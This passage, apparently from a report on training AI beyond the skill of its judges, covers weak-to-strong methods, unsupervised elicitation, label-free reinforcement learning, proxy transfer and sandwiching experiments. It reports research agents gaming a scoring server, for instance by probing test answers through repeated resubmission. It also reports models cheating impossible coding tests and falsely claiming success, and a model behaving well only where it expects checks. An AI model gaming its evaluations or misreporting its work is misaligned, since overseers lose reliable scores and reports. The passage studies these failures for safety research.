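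A program can compute PGR, so the results of a search for better weak-to-strong methods can be checked automatically, even though the methods are meant for tasks whose outputs can't be checked directly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported using AI agents for this search. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a shorter account.

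Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was choosing the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

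Each agent could run experiments in its own isolated workspace, share findings and code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their best PGR was only about three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested an assumption on a small scale.

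Several of the methods used the student's existing knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal grouping of the data, and reached 0.75. Another, which reached 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on each kind of example and combined this with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 per cent probability of being better, but the supervisor labels B as better and is right 60 per cent of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61 per cent, so the method chooses A despite the supervisor's label.

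The comparison favors the agents less than it seems to, because the human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Still, PGR was hard to raise, and the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the supervisor.
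- On coding, where the task was to say whether a program was right, agents ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which model had written each program and used that model's success rate.
- Some trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some changed the prediction for a single test question and resubmitted. If PGR rose, the new answer was correct. They used this to extract the answers to the five questions they were least sure about.

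The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries it considered hacks. Even so, unlimited scoring let the agents select whatever happened to work on the test questions, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' best method to mathematics and coding, adjusting its settings but not its design. PGR was 0.94 on mathematics. On coding it was 0.47, about twice the best human-tuned result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were poor for code.

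Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, it was the method that weighs the supervisor's error rate, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they asked Sonnet only for a one-word choice between replies, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to measurable faults such as deception in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

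Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many subjects could train models to judge research proposals and other work that is hard to check. The agents could make rapid progress here only because the server had the answers, and no such server exists for research proposals.

### Labels that predict one another

If the student's own opinion is so useful, developers might not need the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training examples. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

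U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here P is the probability the model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given all the other labelled examples. The sum is high if each label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being marked true. α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, marking everything true would often score well, since each label would then be easy to predict.

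There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
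4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape from bad early labels. With the published settings, it has an 82 per cent chance of accepting a fall of 2 in the score at the first step and a 21 per cent chance at the thousandth. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Once the search ends, developers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

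The accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on different labels was:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowd labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
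| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM matched correct labels so closely on the first two tasks that the researchers suspected a mistake. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran the algorithm, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code. The Alpaca result shows only that ICM predicted the crowd's view better than single opinions did, not that its own view was better than the crowd's. Each crowd label came from one person, while the test compared the model with a majority vote of four.

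The blog posts give clearer evidence of a model outperforming people. Five annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Prompting a model with people's labels did not bring out its full ability either, whereas ICM reached about 80 per cent accuracy without any labels. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers could confirm that the model was right when the annotators were wrong.

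The researchers also tested whether ICM could replace human preferences in training an assistant. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet against it. A Claude 4 Opus reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The Opus reward model's ratings are fallible, however.

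*Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported a clearer win with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. In reward-model tests with 5,000 examples, ICM's labels likewise did slightly better than human ones for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. On two difficult sets of questions, most reward models were close to guessing, while Sonnet trained on human labels was right 66 per cent of the time. If this pattern held for stronger models, good human labels would become more useful, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

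### When the labels follow the wrong idea

ICM can find only distinctions that are already prominent, or *salient*, in the model. Its developers showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference and did no better than guessing. People still have to describe the task and check that the model interprets the description as intended. The original algorithm could not handle long texts, because all the labelled examples had to fit into one prompt. A later version avoids this limit by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on most of the labels and relabelling the rest.

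A more serious problem arises when another distinction is more salient than the intended one. Labels that sort memos by optimism could be as predictable from one another as labels that sort them by soundness, and they need not contradict each other. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this problem in methods related to ICM, including one that needs less computation and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training.

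Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the two solutions. Extra punctuation or a change of tense lowered accuracy much less, presumably because they were less salient to the model. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, all but one type of method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

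Two other tests were closer to real use. When 99 per cent or more of the training examples were harmless computer commands, most methods became poor at recognising malicious ones. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. A memo's recommendation often depends on similar questions of value, such as how much risk the oven maker should accept.

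Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. All of these results came from datasets with known answers, and some methods needed those answers even to produce their predictions. These methods search inside the model for a pattern that separates statements from their opposites. The pattern does not show which of the two is true, so the researchers used the correct answers to decide.

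The main objection to evidence for elicitation without labels is that researchers need ground truth to find out whether the training worked, even if the training used none. A good score on school mathematics supports using the method on other tasks only if truth is equally salient there. Canavan and colleagues warn of "silent" failures, in which a method goes wrong on an uncheckable task and nobody notices until it causes harm.

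### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can also work without outside labels. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question many times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that one complete round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. With β = 1, its probability would rise from 40 per cent to 64 per cent after one round, 83 after two and 93 after three. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way each time.

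Suppose the policy is right 40 per cent of the time on each of two questions. On the first, its errors are scattered over many wrong answers. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Training on its most common answer makes it always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 40 to 50 per cent and stops there, because the reward contains no information that could correct a wrong answer that is more common than the right one.

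He and colleagues saw a similar rise, followed by a collapse, when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the model's confidence instead caused other problems. A reward for the probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. A reward for average certainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

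These rewards can still be useful on a small set of questions, where He and colleagues found that training did not collapse. They suggest using the rewards to train the model on the very questions it has to answer.

### Proof of the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added an outside check. The policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a system tries to prove the most common answer correct in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, every attempt with that answer earns a reward. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

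If the proof fails, the answer may be wrong or the system may have failed to find a proof. JURY-RL then ranks the remaining answers by how common they are. Suppose five attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. Each attempt that gives 15 gets a reward of about 0.11, the one that gives 20 gets −0.20, and those that give 12 get just below zero. The answer 15 is also unproved, so this rule mainly serves to keep the policy from settling on an unproved answer.

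The average scores on nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability were:

| Model | Before training | Majority answer | Correct answers | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on correct answers, but one comparison casts doubt on small differences in score. One variant also rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed. By the published formula, this is the same as always rewarding the majority answer, yet the variant scored only 28.3 for the small Qwen model and 34.2 for the large one. Either the two set-ups differed in some other way, or results vary by several points between runs.

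About 15 per cent of the answers the system accepted were wrong. Lean checks proofs reliably, but another model first has to translate the problem into Lean and may change the problem in doing so. Translation would be the obstacle for the oven maker's memo, because no formal statement captures whether the company should enter Brazil.

### Rewarding what another model expects

For open-ended writing, there is often no final answer to vote on. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, instead used a second, usually stronger model to supply the reward. Their method, CME-GRPO, gives each token of a response a reward equal to the natural logarithm of the probability that the second model assigns to it. A token with a probability of 50 per cent gets a reward of −0.7, and one with a probability of 1 per cent gets −4.6. The second model writes no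 verdict on the response, so the reward reflects only how predictable the text is to that model.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to about 1.5 billion parameters. Two frontier models compared each trained policy's outputs with those of its starting point and preferred the trained version 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of the time. One policy did nearly as well as a version of the same model trained on preference data, winning 44 per cent of comparisons against it. Part of the gain did not depend on the second model's knowledge, since the trained policy still beat its starting point 55.8 per cent of the time when the second model had random weights, compared with 70 per cent when it was the best real model in that test.

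This reward pulls the policy towards text that the second model would write, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could drift into the second model's style or lose variety. They didn't see this happen, but they didn't test long training runs. The method can transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, but it offers no obvious way to surpass the stronger one. If the policy wrote something true about Brazilian bakeries to which the second model gave a low probability, the reward would go down.

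### Releasing an ability or adding one

Several results suggest that these methods mostly draw out abilities the model already has. On many of the language questions used by Burns and colleagues, showing the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct answers, so the models had little left to learn. In experiments by He and colleagues, a small Qwen model received rewards for confidence on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, it only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its main answer changed, twice for the better. Training on six problems the model got wrong corrected its answers to two others, but those were the same two that had improved when it trained on them directly.

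A common test of whether training added an ability, like the one Zhu and Kang used, is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If an untrained model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100, so training that raises the rate to 60 per cent has not added the ability. Wen, Ankner and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that pretrained models can match or beat their trained versions when k is large enough, even when the training used correct answers. JURY-RL gave better pass@k than training on correct answers, but its main comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether JURY-RL added any ability that model lacked.

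For long tasks, the distinction between releasing skills a model already has and adding new ones is less clear. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the untrained model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the rate to 99 per cent per step, the model will complete the proof 60 per cent of the time. The untrained model could already do each step, so training that only releases existing skills could produce work that neither the model nor its judges could have produced before.

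That requires a signal that favours the right step. Majority votes can supply one when the right step is already the most common, but they do harm when it isn't. Weak labels add some outside information, and the human labels that helped Sonnet on difficult questions evidently added more. Proofs and software tests are the most reliable source, because a common mistake still fails them. He and colleagues argue that such external checks can overcome the limits of the model's own confidence, and report early experiments in which performance kept improving without collapsing.

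### Work that no person has done

Elicitation may be possible even without human examples. The model learned to guess the author of a blog post better than people can from patterns in the text it had read, without being taught to. A model may similarly know enough about ovens, tariffs and bakeries to write a better memo than any consultant, if training can get it to combine what it knows. Elicitation cannot draw out facts the model never learned, such as how bakers will react to a price no company has yet charged. The oven maker needs a survey or a trial sale to find those out.

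Judging new work is harder than recalling or combining facts. The model needs some internal distinction between good and bad work of that kind, and this distinction has to be more salient than the alternatives. Human writing contains much more evidence about which research proposals people admired than about which ones deserved it. A search for coherent labels might therefore end up consistently labeling proposals by what reviewers would like. With the blog posts, the bloggers' own reports would have exposed such a mistake. For a proposal nobody has tried, there is no such record, and the labels would look equally coherent whether they followed merit or fashion.

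## Training on checkable tasks and relying on transfer

Developers who cannot score the work they want can train on a related task that does have reliable answers, and expect the skill to carry over. Bowkis and colleagues call the work itself the *true task* and the easier one the *training proxy*. For the oven maker's memo, the procedure might look like this:

1. Name the true task, which is advising companies on whether to enter a foreign market.
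2. Find a proxy, such as forecasting the first-year sales of companies that entered foreign markets after the model's training data ended.
3. Train the policy on the proxy with RLVR.
4. Justify the claim that a policy that forecasts sales better also gives better advice.

The last step is the hard one because companies that enter a market have usually decided that entry makes sense. A policy trained on their sales therefore learns little about the companies that were right not to enter.

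Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A program can score each prediction against the recorded result. Both tasks require predicting how models behave. A policy that does this well may have learned what makes a model lie, which would help it design a better experiment.

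But the policy learns only how models behave in the existing honesty evaluations. If those evaluations consist of factual questions, while models mostly lie about whether they have finished a task, the policy could predict every result correctly and still design an experiment that misses most of the lies. Training on this proxy can therefore be no more reliable than the evaluations it is based on.

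A good proxy also has to stay good once the policy is in use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because developers can keep training on data from real use. They worry more about whether doing well on the proxy indicated doing well on the true task in the first place.

### Validating a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to find out whether training on a proxy transfers to the true task. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict performance on the true task from the training alone. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with debate or another form of scalable oversight, and check whether the training improved the results.

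The second approach is circular: developers chose a proxy because they could not evaluate the true task, but they must evaluate the true task to learn whether the proxy worked. A theory partly avoids this problem, but researchers can test its predictions only on tasks whose results they can check.

Validation needs far fewer evaluations than training. If a panel of experts charged $2,000 to review one memo carefully, a developer might pay for 100 reviews but not for the hundreds of thousands that a training run could need. Bowkis and colleagues likewise suggest that training on a proxy and checking the transfer with an oversight method may be more efficient than training on that method's verdicts. If the panel is used only for validation, training also never rewards the policy for exploiting it.

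In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests a more indirect test. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see whether it improves at level 2. Improvement would be some evidence that skill also carries over to level 3.

This evidence is about the process that produced an answer, not the answer itself. Carlsmith compares relying on it to a detective believing a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented so much detail. The evidence is unreliable if the model deliberately behaves well wherever it expects people to check. It can also be unreliable without any deception, if level 3 requires something new. For example, estimating demand for ovens in all of Brazil is mostly a larger version of estimating it in São Paulo, but deciding how much risk the company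 should accept is a different kind of problem.

### Where proxies come from

Forecasts are attractive for training because they can be checked against what happens. A common penalty for a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an importer has a 70 per cent chance of meeting its sales target. A forecast of 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent and 0.30 for one of 100 per cent. A policy minimises its expected penalty by stating the true probability.

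However, a policy can score well with little understanding. If four in five such ventures fail, a policy that always gives an 80 per cent chance of failure has an expected penalty of only 0.16, without using any information about ovens. Forecasting also gives no practice in deciding which questions the memo should address.

Some work can be scored by its later effects. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document about company culture, which is hard to judge directly but might affect profits. Similarly, a good idea for making models more capable should eventually raise their benchmark scores. These rewards arrive late, and a company's profits depend on much more than one document.

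Past research offers many outcomes to predict, but they are poor measures of quality. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which papers will gather citations faster. Frontier models did badly, and *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from groups of AI agents with papers that human researchers released after a cutoff date. A match shows that the agents anticipated what researchers would choose to work on, which need not have been the best choice. In a blind comparison of the unmatched proposals and papers, experts rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed, so the agents differed from researchers in more than their choice of topics. But a policy trained to match later papers would get no reward for a good idea that nobody pursued.

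Developers can also pay experts to label judgements, as the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines did in 2026. Expert labels can come closest to the true task, since a consultant can label exactly the decision that matters, such as whether a memo's evidence supports its recommendation. However, training then relies on fallible judges again, and the labels will contain any mistakes that the experts share.

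An expert's finished answer can provide a reward without anyone judging the policy's output. This is the idea behind JEPO, an algorithm that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The policy reasons about a question, and the reward depends on how probable that reasoning makes the expert's reference answer. For a question x, reasoning c and reference answer a, the aim is to raise

log E_c[π(a | x, c)]

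where E_c is the average over all the reasoning the policy might write. This is hard to optimise directly, so JEPO raises E_c[log π(a | x, c)] instead. By a result called Jensen's inequality, this quantity is never larger than the first, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum. In outline, each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several pieces of reasoning about the question.
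2. A program calculates the log probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after each one.
3. The update makes reasoning with an above-average result more likely and the rest less likely.
4. The policy also learns by imitation to give the reference answer after its reasoning.

If one piece of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 20 per cent and another gives it 5 per cent, the logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61 and −3.00. The first is 0.69 above their average and the second is 0.69 below, so the update favours the first piece of reasoning.

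Tang and colleagues found that JEPO worked about as well as RLVR on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It did better than imitation alone on proofs, but the test measured the probability the policy assigned to the reference proofs, not whether its own proofs were correct. JEPO is less promising for long memos. The probability of a thousand-word reference depends heavily on the expert's wording, and reasoning that led to better advice than the expert's could earn a lower reward.

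### The dispute over transfer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling, think that training on a broad enough range of tasks will carry over to fuzzy work, so developers won't need a carefully chosen proxy for each true task. Pretraining is a precedent, since models that learned to predict many kinds of text acquired abilities nobody had specifically trained. Much of the skill used in fuzzy work is also used in checkable work. A policy that has learned from thousands of programming tasks to test an assumption before building on it might do the same when working on a tariff. Carlsmith is more cautious, but he already finds frontier models better than most smart undergraduates at philosophy, which has no answer key.

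Bowkis and colleagues doubt that progress in fields such as writing is evidence of transfer from checkable tasks. People can judge most writing reliably, so the progress more likely comes from training on human feedback or on a model's criticism of its own work. That training would not work for research whose flaws people consistently miss.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the way AI companies train their models is evidence against strong transfer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he points to firms that supply them with practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if models were close to learning as people do. AI companies wouldn't need a separate environment for each kind of office work if practice at a few carried over to the rest.

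In *the next paradigm*, Patel adds that "grindability", or how easily a model can practise a task repeatedly, is just as important as verifiability. Low grindability could explain slow progress even on tasks with excellent checks, as could Karpathy's requirement that practice be easy to restart. A simulated market would let a model practise entering Brazil many times, but the model would be learning how the simulation works.

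The philosopher Toby Ord expects models to improve less on fuzzy work than on checkable work, and perhaps to level off at a lower standard. Partial transfer could cause this. Suppose every ten points gained on checkable tasks add three points on memos. A model that improves from 40 to 100 per cent on the checkable tasks would gain 18 points on memos and then have nothing left to learn from those tasks. Harder checkable tasks would allow more training, but they might still not teach the skills that only memos require.

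Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is more worried about subtle, correlated failures. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model can then repeat the same flaw across hundreds of studies.

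Bowkis and colleagues cite cases in which current models behaved badly on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they may not know whether a research question has an answer.

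Carlsmith's narrower concern is *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He distinguishes it from research that aims to improve a number and research that experiments or mathematics can test. He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental research, because people have a good record of evaluating it. They have a much weaker record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, where disagreements can last for centuries. Some safety research is similar, such as deciding which dangers a much stronger model would pose.

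Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual here because it made predictions that others could test. Carlsmith thinks automated experimental research could help with conceptual research, for example by running many studies of how skills transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. He also thinks it is dangerous to wait for transfer to solve the problem, because if models become good at conceptual work only after long training on measurable tasks, they may by then be powerful enough to be much more dangerous.

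### Paid work and research judgement

The clearest evidence for the optimists comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

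That is a very large improvement in 13 months on work that no simple program can score. But people can judge a finished freelance project, so developers could have trained models on similar work directly. The index therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from transfer. Success on freelance projects also may not extend to ordinary employment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

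Research judgement has improved much less, at least on the available test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these was 77 per cent.

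Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic work. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

If skill at checkable work carried over strongly to research judgement, these newer models should have done better. But the evidence is limited. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question focus too much on how directly each one answers it. Better instructions might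 correct this.

The researchers and Fable might have given different answers if the test had allowed more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable used little text for reasoning and could not search the web.

A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with their mistakes. Suppose two researchers each identify the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 77 per cent agreement implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. A model with perfect judgement would then score only about 87 per cent. If the researchers share mistakes, their accuracy could be much lower at the same level of agreement. TASTE can therefore show that a model falls short of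 experts' shared preferences, but not that it has surpassed the experts.

### From benchmarks to a separate audit

Transfer is easier to study when researchers can measure results on both the training tasks and the tasks the training should transfer to. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports such measurements for ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

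The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, a program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, a measure similar to PGR. It combined these shares using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gets 40 per cent overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

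The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for flattery, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking. Those scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so the researchers ran three further tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults |
| The same method applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement on the unseen benchmark carried over |
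| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour | Better behaviour for almost every fault and length of conversation |

The Petri audit is the strongest of the three because the researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. They also found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, which supports using several different proxies for the same true task. A policy trained only to forecast oven sales could rely on a pattern found only in sales, but that pattern would help less if the policy also had to predict customs delays and repair costs.

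The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence of the value of fast feedback than of who has better ideas. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported methods came from those 39.

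In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best result closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Petri produced both the score Sonnet was optimising and the final result, so this trial is weaker evidence of transfer.

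Every fault in the study already had tests. As Anthropic acknowledges, some faults may be too rare or too new to have any, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also accept that good results on a new deception test don't show that the same agents could judge a research agenda.

They propose two further training proxies that might extend the method. One is predicting whether an experiment will succeed before running it, which would help when each experiment takes days instead of half an hour. The other is predicting which new faults will appear in the next generation of models, using only what researchers knew about the previous one. The answers for training would come from past generations, whose faults are already known. A forecaster trained this way would still have to extrapolate if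 the next generation changed in ways that earlier ones had not.

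## Testing whether a model has passed its judges

A developer who has trained a policy to write market-entry memos still has to find out whether the memos are better than the judges could have written. The memos have no answer key, but the developer can run the same training method on a similar task with known answers and use those answers only to score the trained model. A good score shows that the method worked on that task. The developer then has to argue that the task is similar enough to memo writing for the method to have worked there too.

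### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts, a design called *sandwiching*. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model using the method, without help from the experts or their writing. Once the group is satisfied, the experts score the model's work. If it is poor, researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that succeeds at the first attempt on a new task, because nobody will be able to report a failure once models outperform the experts too.

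In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in which the method was just to chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. One task, MMLU, consists of exam questions on many subjects. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes participants had per question.

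| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By these figures, one person with the assistant closed 55 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the MMLU exam questions, and 63 per cent on the stories. The expert figure for MMLU is only a guess at how well a committee of specialists would do.

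Participants got better answers by questioning the assistant closely. They asked for a quotation and searched the story for it, or asked about each answer choice separately and cleared the conversation in between. They also believed some false claims that the assistant made confidently. On the exam questions where the group was most confident, its vote was right only 81 per cent of the time.

Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for an uncheckable task. They also left out the best of the five participants on each task, who had scored 84 and 89 per cent without the assistant. These two people were too skilled to serve as the non-experts the experiment required, but leaving them out may hide cases in which the assistant doesn't help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other research has found that the benefits of human–AI teams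 depend heavily on the task.

Business students could test a method for judging memos by using it to get the best advice they can about Brazil from the model. Consultants who know the country could then score the advice. Success would show that students can get expert-level work from a model that has more knowledge than they do. It would not show whether the method works beyond the experts' level, where the model can no longer draw on knowledge that people have already written down.

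### A weaker model as the judge

Training can take hundreds of thousands of verdicts, more than most studies can collect from people. Researchers therefore often use a weaker model in place of the non-experts, as in the experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation and debate training. They can then train many policies and change one part of the method at a time.

Grades that experts gave earlier can serve as the hidden answers. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, used lawyers' grades to test how reliably Claude Opus 4.8 judged legal documents. Its agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.67 when it judged four criteria at once to 0.54 when it judged twenty.

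These experiments don't show how people would respond to the same method. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on models. A method that fails with a model as the judge might therefore still work with people, or the reverse.

### Answers that arrive later

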